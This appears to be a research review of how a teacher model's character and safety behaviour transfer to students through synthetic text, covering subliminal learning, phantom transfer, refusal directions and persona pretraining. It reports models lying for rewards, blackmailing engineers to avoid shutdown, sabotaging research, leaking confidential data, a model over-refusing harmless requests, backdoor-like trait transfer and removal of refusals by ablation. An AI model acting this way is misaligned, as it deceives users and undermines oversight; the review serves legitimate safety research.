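In scenarios that promised a reward for lying, GLM lied 63–69% of the time with no instructions and 22% of the time when told it was Claude. This drop is weak evidence that the Claude persona has better morals, because the control instructions also reduced lying. Telling GLM that it was ChatGPT, GLM, or a helpful assistant lowered the rate to between 20% and 40%, and an instruction containing only the date lowered it to 43%. Kimi lied in about 1% of trials regardless of the name it was given. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B lied most of the time, and did so slightly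 more often when told they were Claude.

For GLM, then, the useful cue was mostly "assistant", and "Claude" added nothing measurable. The name did push GLM's style towards a caricature of Claude's. As Claude, GLM used the phrase "I appreciate" in 61% of its responses, compared with 1% for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model's stated name can be unreliable evidence, as Kimi's case shows. On 17 July, Kimi's output identified it as Claude in four of ten runs. Three days later this no longer happened, apparently because the company had changed something on its servers.

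### Refusals before any safety training

Base models refuse harmful requests quite often on their own. A student's refusals can therefore be credited to its safety-trained teacher only if the student would otherwise have complied.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to the chat models built on them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so they probably missed some refusals.

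Kissane and colleagues also tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same means. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. They calculated a "refusal direction" by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing this direction from the activations almost eliminated refusals, even when the direction had been calculated from the chat model. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models had already learned in pretraining.

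Both models came out after ChatGPT, so they may have learned to refuse from chatbot refusals in their pretraining web text. But the third model, LLaMA 1, was trained on data that predate ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. It gave short, blunt refusals or claimed not to understand the request, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing.

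A commenter on the post doubted that these were pure base models, and Pythia 12B was then tested as a check. Pythia is a research model trained on the Pile, a public text collection that is older than ChatGPT. It refused 13% of the requests. With an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of those replies were again claims of incapacity.

So some refusal occurs without a safety-trained teacher. One commenter's explanation is that assistants quite commonly refuse instructions, especially harmful ones. A second commenter agreed, and added that a base model would probably portray a "henchman" as having far fewer scruples. This fits the idea that personas, as well as models, have alignment priors. The style of refusal may have a different source, since only the post-ChatGPT models refused like chatbots.

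Even that difference has other possible explanations. Another commenter pointed out that Qwen2's developers had trained it on text by earlier Qwen models and on examples of instructions being followed, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its data. LLaMA 1 is also less capable and sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that, with only three models, they couldn't separate the effect of leaked chatbot text from the effects of deliberate synthetic data, filtering or capability.

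### Has chatbot text changed how base models play an AI?

Students very probably pick up self-descriptions from the visible content of the teacher's text. The base version of OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers to the identity questions. Training it on 1,000 answers written by people, none of which mentioned AI, raised this to 45.5%. So merely learning to answer questions as an assistant makes the base model more likely to identify itself as ChatGPT or a related model.

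*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* searched OLMo-3's public pretraining data for model names and found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. A mention need not be model output, since a newspaper article about ChatGPT also counts. But people also paste whole conversations onto web pages, and in one that the search found, Claude describes itself as helpful, harmless and honest. A developer who collects that page adds a safety-trained teacher's self-description to the training data without generating any synthetic text.

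Across nine base models, a teacher's style had more effect on the student's claimed identity when the base model's training data had a more recent cutoff date. Training on GPT-4o's answers affected every model except Pythia, the oldest. The newer models also moved towards Claude after training on Claude's answers, but only Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 moved towards Gemini. This pattern is consistent with models learning each chatbot's character from the web as that chatbot becomes popular. However, the nine models also differ in size and developer, and larger models showed more transfer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff date.

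None of these results shows that chatbot text has made base models behave better. A model can learn from the web that AI systems are called ChatGPT, apologise and often use lists, and still deceive people as readily as before. Testing for an improvement would require training two base models that differ only in whether their web text includes chatbot output, then comparing their behaviour.

Chatbot text on the web still affects the comparisons in the additive model, which treat ordinary web text as free of any teacher's influence. This is only roughly true of text collected since late 2022. If the first chatbot text added to a corpus has the largest effect, a recent web corpus already contains part of t, and adding more of a teacher's writing to it would make the teacher look less influential than it is.

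### Which parts of the persona did these studies measure?

Most of the studies measured a single part of the aligned persona, and many of them didn't vary the teacher at all.

| Work | What differed between the models or conditions | Part of the persona measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Bubeck and colleagues | Textbooks or web text, along with model size and developer | Closest to refusals: avoiding toxic and biased completions |
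| Gudibande and colleagues | Amount of ChatGPT text | Refusals, measured indirectly through toxicity |
| Li, Zhuang and colleagues; Krishna and Jain | Finished models from many developers | Self-description, mostly name and maker |
| *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* | Teacher, with human answers as a control | Self-description, plus stated values on China for one student |
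| *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* | The name in the model's instructions | Self-description, and actions in the form of written lies for a reward |
| Kissane and colleagues | Base model or chat model | Refusals |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Teacher, with the same templates | Stated values, in this case compassion |

The two comparisons that varied the teacher but not the prompts measured names, opinions and compassion. Neither tested whether students of different teachers act differently when being honest or safe would mean giving something up.

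## Can a teacher's character pass through text that does not show it?

Deleting refusals, disclaimers and moral endings from the teacher's output might not be enough to remove the teacher's influence. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers written by a model with that preference. They named this effect subliminal learning. The work has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

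### From owls to numbers and back

The researchers start with one model, such as GPT-4.1 nano, and turn a copy of it into a teacher by giving it a trait, either with an instruction to love owls or by fine-tuning. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the remaining sequences, without the owl instruction, and ask it questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

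The student's preference for owls rises substantially. Cloud and colleagues compared this student with the original model and with a student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without any instruction about owls. They needed the second comparison because fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which model wrote them.

The size of the effect varies a lot between animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 sequences per teacher. The model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards, but a love of dolphins did not transfer.

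Misalignment can pass to a student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher generate numbers, then removed those with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, they had the teacher write out its reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. Students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

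*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI tool for studying how models work, reports a related experiment. A student trained only on safe answers from a biased teacher responded unsafely to 48.6% of questions about chemistry laboratory safety, compared with 20.3% for the model without this training and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Scientific American that she suspected the filters had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers can't identify which ones go with a trait any better than chance.

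Tests with different base models are more convincing. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained an overlooked reference to owls, the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but Cloud and colleagues think this is because both started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model).

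### Why the starting point matters

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two models share an initialisation if their training started from the same parameter values. Cloud and colleagues proved that when a teacher and student share an initialisation, a single small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher's own update, whatever the outputs are about.

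A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why. Suppose its answer to a number question is a + b, its liking for owls is a, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1, which also changes its number answer to 0.1. The student also starts with both parameters at 0 and is trained only on the teacher's number answer, 0.1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the answer, so it raises a and b equally, to 0.05 each. The student's number answer now matches the teacher's, and its liking for owls is 0.05, half of the teacher's.

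The general argument has the same form. Let Δ_T be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a matrix that records how strongly each parameter influences each output on the student's training data. If the changes are small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ_T. A student that minimises the squared difference, with a step of size η, changes its own parameters by

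Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the trait made no difference to the teacher's outputs on this data, and in that case the student doesn't move. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small step that reduced some error L, then the student's step can't increase L.

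This fails when the base models differ. Suppose another model's liking for owls is −a instead of a. Matching the teacher's number answer still raises a to 0.05, but that lowers this student's liking for owls. In the equations, the student has its own matrix in place of J, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. If the two models have different numbers of parameters, the product is undefined. The teacher's outputs also differ from the student's for many reasons unrelated to the trait.

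The theorem covers only one small training step, and it assumes that the student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities. The experiments with numbers used filtered samples of text instead. The theorem also guarantees only that the student will not move away from the teacher, and its movement toward the teacher could be tiny or zero. A student that moved almost at right angles to the teacher would satisfy the theorem but learn almost nothing about owls.

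Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained a student with the same initialisation only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

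The student's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (0 is a right angle and 1 is perfect agreement). But the cosine was positive on 78% of steps, and the small gains added up. When the experimenters removed the helpful component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces the effect to the layers that feed both sets of outputs. The teacher's digit training changes those layers, and a student that copies the spare outputs partly recreates the change.

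### Would safety training travel too?

The theorem applies to both good and bad traits. In the toy model, a teacher trained to dislike owls would have a = −0.1, and its student would end up at −0.05. If L is the error that safety training reduces, the student's step can't increase that error either. So in principle, a safety-trained teacher could make its student safer through text about chemistry or cooking.

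Tests with likes and dislikes partly support this. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. For owls, the rates were 9% and 0%. However, the students of hostile teachers gave the hated thing a higher probability than the base model did. The students' internal representations of unrelated images also showed a similar shift towards the trait whether the teacher loved or hated it. A student may therefore pick up the subject of its teacher's preference more reliably than whether the teacher liked or disliked it. If this also applies to safety, a teacher with a strong aversion to deception could make deception more prominent in its student's outputs, though this is speculation.

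The closest work on a safety trait, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), tests whether an aligned teacher can realign a misaligned student using data unrelated to safety. It also varies the teacher and the data separately, and concludes that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data determine its size. This is consistent with good traits transferring the same way as bad ones. But realigning a student that was made misaligned is different from making an ordinary student safer. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an ordinary safety-trained assistant can do the second through unrelated text.

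The control groups in existing experiments can't settle this. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the students of aligned teachers stayed aligned, but they were presumably well behaved at the start and had little room to improve. In *Mechanist*, the ordinary teacher's student did two points better than the untrained model, which may well be noise. The student was also trained on visibly safe answers, so it could have learned from their content.

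Most of these experiments also cannot test whether a teacher passes on its safety training. The student starts as a finished chat assistant, and the control teacher is the same assistant with no added trait, so Δ_T = 0 and the teacher has nothing to pass on. A proper test would start the student from the base model, before any safety training, and use the assistant built on that base model as the teacher. Δ_T would then be the whole of post-training, including tone and format as well as safety. Because this is a large change made over many steps, the theorem would not guarantee any transfer.

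*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used teachers with a favourite animal to paraphrase ordinary sentences faithfully, then trained students on the paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. This result bears directly on AI-risk text, where a harmless teacher writes about harmful characters.

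So the topic of the text made little difference to the hidden influence. If a safety-trained teacher's character passed in this way, it would reach the student through a story about a murderous AI as easily as through an article about soup. In the additive model, this influence would be part of t, not i, and a comparison with matched neutral documents would cancel it. But the experiment used the same model as teacher and student, and a favourite animal is much simpler than a set of values.

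### Some traits transfer better than others

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest why some traits don't transfer. An instruction such as "You love cats" pushes a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the input. Researchers can produce a similar effect by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. The students learned to push their activations in nearly the same direction as their teacher's. When the experimenters cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing, the students picked up almost none of the trait.

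The explanation also predicts which traits will not pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the steering vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's preferences, and none of these four preferences passed to a student. The explanation also fits the failure of traits to pass between different models, because two models usually represent the same concept by different directions.

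An aligned persona is more complicated than a love of cats, and some parts of it may transfer more easily than others. Refusals seem the most likely to transfer, since Kissane and colleagues traced most refusals in two base models to a single direction. A single direction seems less likely to make a model admit an expensive mistake. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviour can transfer, including better letter counting, a hidden trigger and a tendency to hack in agentic tasks. It also reports that the effect is sensitive to the precise setup.

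The teacher may not need to write the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's in 17 of the 48 versions of the experiment. A safety-trained model that scores another model's answers might therefore, in principle, pass on some of its character through the scores.

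### Is it a side effect of cheap fine-tuning?

Many experiments on open models, including Cloud and colleagues', use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank controls how complicated the add-on's changes can be. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

Their main evidence is that the effect rises and then falls as the rank increases. Qwen students of the wolf-loving teacher named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. They suggest that, at certain ranks, the easiest way for a student to reproduce the teacher's numbers is to adopt the preference behind them.

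The effect also depended on the prompt. The rank-32 student was trained with a system prompt saying that it was Qwen. When the test prompt left this out, the student named wolves only 12.9% of the time. A model that behaved safely only under its training prompt would not have much of an aligned persona. The effect also vanished when the researchers trained and tested without the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, which pretraining documents don't normally have.

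Blank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about full fine-tuning. Students trained this way still learned something of the steering vector, but more weakly, and subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank training.

LoRA may not be the whole explanation. Kitkana and Arora saw clear transfer when they trained whole networks without LoRA, although the networks were tiny and learned from exact outputs instead of sampled text. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also lists a LessWrong post from July 2026 in its references. According to the post's title, the effect occurs at every rank, given enough data and the right learning rate.

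The dispute affects how much subliminal learning matters for synthetic data in general. Developers normally adjust all of a model's parameters in pretraining and midtraining. If Nief and colleagues are right, a teacher's hidden influence at those stages would be small even with a shared initialisation, and would mainly concern people who adapt finished models by training only a small number of parameters. The evidence so far suggests that the effect is fragile in open models, but it doesn't rule out a stronger effect under other settings.

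### Transfer between model families

A different effect does cross between unrelated models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used teachers with an instruction to favour a particular subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, while they answered everyday requests. Filters then removed every answer with a recognisable reference to the subject or any detectable sympathy for it. The experimenters trained students from several families on what was left and asked them to name their favourites. These students learned from answers by a Gemma 3 teacher:

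| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism | Named either after training on a neutral teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% | 0% |

No filter that Draganov and colleagues tested reliably stopped the transfer, and neither did having another model paraphrase every answer. The theorem can't explain this because it requires the teacher and student to share an initialisation, which a Gemma teacher and a Llama student do not.

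The likely explanation is that the text carries a meaningful signal too faint to find in any single answer. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the same measure for an unbiased model's answers, and averaged over the whole dataset. They then looked for the words closest to the result. The closest words included "telly" and "bloke" for GPT-4.1's answers favouring the United Kingdom, and "compassion" and "dignity" for those favouring Catholicism.

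When an unbiased version of the same teacher was available for comparison, a term related to the bias appeared among the 20 closest words for 97% of the biased datasets, with a false-positive rate of 7%. When the teacher was unknown, the detection rate fell to 57% and the false-positive rate rose to 11%. The method detects the subject of a bias but not whether the teacher favored or opposed it.

This makes phantom transfer more like the visible routes than like subliminal learning with numbers. A safety-trained teacher could well leave a similar trace, such as a slight preference for gentle wording across a million articles, even if no single article contains anything a reader would call a disclaimer. But this is an inference from teachers that were explicitly instructed to favour something, which an ordinary assistant is not. Draganov and colleagues also measured favourite subjects rather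 than safety.

They also found that the strength of the effect depended on the share of biased answers rather than their number. 2,000 biased answers among 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. If pretraining works the same way, a wholly synthetic corpus would be much more susceptible to this effect than a web corpus with 1% of added documents.

GPT-4.1 also failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently aligned model may refuse to adopt such a persona whatever its instructions. If so, safety training can limit the bad traits a teacher passes on, even if it doesn't make the teacher pass on good ones.

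### Removing the harmful actions from an agent's records

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, looked for a similar effect in records of AI agents at work, which show step by step how an agent used software tools and what resulted. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on several sets of about 1,000 synthetic records each, then tested how often it leaked confidential information in a scenario unlike its training tasks.

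| Training records | Teacher | Leaking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 4.6% |
| Records with adversarial actions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9% |
| The same records with those actions removed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6% |
| Records written as benign from the start | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records written as benign from the start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | Not part of this experiment | 7.3% |

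Removing the adversarial actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the teacher's instructions had also affected the rest of the record. This is plausible, but Gemini wrote the benign records from scratch, so they differed in other ways too. In Dixit's example, they use different tools in a different order. Dixit leaves open whether the influence lies in the tool names or the order of steps.

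The rows for benign records are more relevant to an ordinary safety-trained teacher, because they involve no adversarial instruction. Students of both Gemini and Claude still leaked more than the original model. This doesn't show that the teachers passed on a bad character, because harmless fine-tuning can itself erode a model's safety training. The ToolACE result gives a rough idea of how much erosion to expect.

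The gap between Gemini's student and Claude's is better evidence of a teacher's influence, since both teachers had the same tasks and instructions. But the 95% confidence intervals nearly overlap, at 13.2–17.8% for Gemini's student and 9.0–13.1% for Claude's. The result also comes from a single scenario, and the students showed no scheming in a different set of tests.

### Which students share a starting point with their teacher?

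A student trained from scratch on a commercial model's text starts from random parameters, so it doesn't share an initialisation with its teacher. Phi-1.5 was such a student, as were the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained with documents from GPT-5 Mini and other commercial models. The theorem doesn't apply to these students, and the failed transfers from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen suggest that they would learn nothing subliminally. They could still pick up their teachers' visible habits, or a faint signal spread across the corpus.

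A student fine-tuned from the teacher's base model does share the teacher's initialisation. This happens when a developer trains a base model on answers from an earlier assistant built on it, or when a researcher trains an open base model on answers from its official chat version. In these cases, the effects of the teacher's safety training might pass to the student through answers about soil chemistry, even after someone has deleted every refusal. This may depend on the training method, as the dispute over LoRA suggests.

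Outsiders can't always tell whether two models have a common origin. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which shows that models with different names can have one. Despite GPT-4.1 nano's name, traits did not pass reliably between it and the other GPT models.

Safety can also pass between unrelated models if the training is openly about safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters made larger Llama models safer. The students wrote their own responses to safety prompts, and the teacher corrected their predictions word by word.

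## How strongly can teacher-written text shape a student's character when that is the aim?

Some researchers deliberately use teacher-written text to give a student a particular character. Their experiments show how far synthetic text can change a student and how much text it takes. The experiments do not measure the accidental effect, because the researchers chose the content to teach particular values. If a developer tells a teacher to condemn deception on a million web pages, the student trains on those condemnations, and a teacher without safety training might have written much the same ones. In the additive model, such an experiment measures t together with the effect of the chosen subject matter.

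### Moral comments inside web pages

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, add an assistant's moral comments to ordinary web text. They gave the teacher a constitution, a list of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and power, along with the first part of a web page. The teacher wrote a short first-person reaction and cited any articles that applied. The researchers inserted this reaction where the excerpt ended, after a marker that would later open the assistant's turns in chat. In an invented example, a page of sales tips breaks off after recommending a fake countdown timer, and the assistant comments that this pressures buyers instead of giving them reasons.

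The comments went into 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Half of this text came from pages that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and half from a random sample of other pages. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text. The classifier's flags were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents from the most severe category and judged 61% of them benign.

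Minder and colleagues trained five students at each of two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At each size, one student was trained on the ordinary corpus and one on the corpus without the flagged pages. The other three were given the comments throughout pretraining, in its final stage, or both. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which the same teacher had written the answers with the constitution in its instructions.

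One test, ConstitutionEval, has 678 questions with four possible actions each, only one of which complies with the constitution. The other, AIRiskDilemmas, offers two actions in situations the training never targeted. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The table shows the advantage of the student trained with comments throughout pretraining over the student trained on the ordinary corpus.

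| Test | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All constitution questions | 37% against 26% correct | 66.7% against 55.2% correct |
| Hard constitution questions | About 6 points better | About 18 points better |
| Dilemmas | 2.2 points fewer risky choices | 18.2 points fewer risky choices |

The larger student's dilemma result is a big effect for such a small share of the training text. Minder and colleagues conclude that the student had learned the constitution's underlying principles and not just its explicit rules. However, the constitution has sections on honesty and on power, so dilemmas about deception and power-seeking apply partly familiar values to new situations. The larger student also read five times as much text, so the comparison can't show whether size or training made the difference. Each result comes from one training run and was scored by the probabilities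 the model assigned to the written options, rather than by how it acted.

The comments also did not help with every kind of risk. They helped most with deception, gaming of performance measures, power-seeking and privacy violations. The student trained on the ordinary corpus did best on corrigibility failures, where an AI resists people's attempts to modify it. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would miss this exception, which is important because resistance to modification is one of the main subjects of AI-risk text.

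Among the larger students, those that read comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest of 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The first group's rankings resembled those of six leading chat models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than chance would predict. This is some evidence that these students moved towards the values of a typical safety-trained assistant, but it doesn't show whether the teacher's own character or the constitution caused the change.

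### What did the same teacher's neutral text do?

At the smaller size, Minder and colleagues also trained a student on summaries of the documents instead of the moral comments. This is close to a matched neutral control, because the same teacher added short passages to the same kind of corpus, but without the moral content. The student trained on summaries did about as well on the constitution questions as the one trained on the ordinary corpus. It was slightly better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

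This teacher's prose alone seems to have passed on little of the teacher's character. Third-person moral comments also raised the constitution score only slightly, although they expressed similar judgements. The student apparently benefited most from text in which an assistant spoke in the first person.

This is some of the most direct evidence on the accidental effect, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. The student of the ordinary corpus was also trained on 300,000 of the teacher's answers in post-training, so it may already have picked up most of what the teacher could pass on. The summaries were a tiny part of the corpus, and a corpus written entirely by a teacher could well have a larger effect. Even the moral comments hardly changed the dilemma results at this size, so the summaries were unlikely to.

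### How much depends on post-training?

The two larger students in the table scored almost the same before post-training. The one trained on the comments answered 52.1% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 49.3% for the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap on the dilemmas was 2.8 points, and it grew to 18.2 points after both students went through the same post-training.

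The post-training also had to resemble the comments. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers from the conversation datasets, which did not follow the constitution, the comments gave the student little advantage on the dilemmas. They call this requirement persona binding, meaning post-training has to attach the assistant to the character the student learned earlier.

They tested this more directly by removing every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The student pretrained on the comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five such tests. The student pretrained on the ordinary corpus never cited it, because its training gave it no information about the article. Some of what the first student said as an assistant must therefore have come from pretraining.

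The answers used in post-training affected jailbreak success more than the comments did. At the smaller size, attacks succeeded 35.1–43.7% of the time after post-training on the original answers and 13.9–19.4% after post-training on the constitutional ones. That is a drop of about 20 points, while the five students within each group differed by less than 9 points. Teachers wrote most of the text in both sets, because 90% of the prompts came from a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The sets differed in the teacher and its instructions, so this isn't a comparison of synthetic with human answers.

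The resulting refusals were fragile. Removing the refusal direction from the larger models' activations made all of them vulnerable, and refusals fell most in those trained on the comments. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples also weakened refusals, raising the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to 20–60%. After these changes, the students that had read comments from the start also did worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, but they still did better than the other students. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry data largely restored both refusals and values.

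These results suggest that a student trained on an ordinary synthetic corpus could learn its teacher's character in pretraining but show little of it until post-training on similar answers. A test of the base model alone might therefore miss the teacher's influence. This is an inference, since the character in these experiments was deliberately uniform and always followed the same marker.

### Rewriting harmful pages and adding refusals

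Another approach is to change the web text itself. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM with several changes to its data:

- A safety classifier, trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, filtered 600 billion tokens of text.
- Llama-3.1-8B rewrote harmful web pages to explain their context and risks, producing about 100 billion tokens.
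- Dialogues based on the most harmful pages showed one speaker making a dangerous request and another declining and giving a reason.
- "Moral education" texts presented similar lessons in the style of blogs and articles.
- Tags marked unsafe passages, so that the finished model could avoid continuations that were likely to lead to one.

In one example, the teacher turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. It kept the subject and basic facts but changed who was speaking and how they judged the events. The teacher's instructions required explicit disclaimers and sentences that would be safe when read alone, so the synthetic text contained many of the features that a safety-trained teacher might add unprompted.

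Maini and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, with no loss on standard ability benchmarks. This large drop came from the whole package, which included filtering and tags as well as teacher-written text. The parts also had different aims. The rewriting was meant to keep useful facts that a filter would discard, while the dialogues demonstrated refusals. Many of the dialogues gave the speakers personal names or occupations instead of "User" and "Assistant", so that a student might learn refusal as something people do, not only chatbots.

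A later comparison suggests that much of SafeLM's safety was a readiness to refuse. When Minder and colleagues tested the finished model, it resisted jailbreaks better than their own small students, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6–17.2% for theirs. It also scored lowest on their constitution questions, though these favour students trained on that constitution. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, its refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3%, and jailbreaks succeeded more often. The change in refusals shows that much of SafeLM's behaviour came from its post-training.

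*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that safe data is not enough, because a model can combine harmless facts and skills into harmful behaviour. Its method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, regularly inserts short judgements into the training text about whether the preceding text is safe. In 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on educational web pages, this made the models better at recognising unsafe text and substantially reduced the success of attacks, including attacks that retrain the model.

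They also built an artificial medical setting, designed to make it easy for a model to infer unsafe behaviour from entirely safe training data. Inserted judgements prevented this better than filtering or rewriting did. Removing AI-risk text might have a similar limitation to filtering, but such inferences may be harder to draw from real text.

### Stories and advice from the laboratories

Anthropic has tried this kind of training on much more capable students. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) addresses a problem with earlier Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspected that the models' safety training, which was mostly chat, did not cover situations where an AI uses software tools, and that in those situations the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters.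 In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well, followed by ordinary chat examples. This student misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of post-training that rewards a model for good answers.

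This supports the idea that text about AI characters can change how a model acts, at least in scenarios with simulated tools. It is weaker evidence about safety-trained teachers, because Kutasov and colleagues write that a "pre-trained model" produced the stories, which may mean a base model. If so, the benefit of the stories did not depend on a safety-trained teacher.

Their experiments with chat data are more informative about what a teacher passes on by default. They collected about 10,000 transcripts of Claude in scenarios resembling the tests, and kept only those in which it behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then told the teacher to reason about its values and deleted that instruction from the training data. The best version of this method lowered the rate to about 3%. Both sets of transcripts showed good behaviour,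 but the second more often included reasons for it.

Another dataset, of only 3 million tokens, worked about as well. In it, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and Claude gives a considered answer, then rewrites it to follow its constitution more closely. Without the rewriting step, the student misbehaved 19% of the time, nearly as often as the original model.

A safety-trained teacher's ordinary, unrevised answers therefore had a modest effect, while text that the same teacher had carefully revised had a large one. This comparison probably underestimates how much unrevised answers can affect other students, because Claude already behaved like Claude and had little to learn from its own answers. A base model, or a student from another developer, might gain more from them.

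In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a developer's rules for its model before the usual alignment training. They found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents discussed. Teacher-written documents can therefore change what a student learns from other data.

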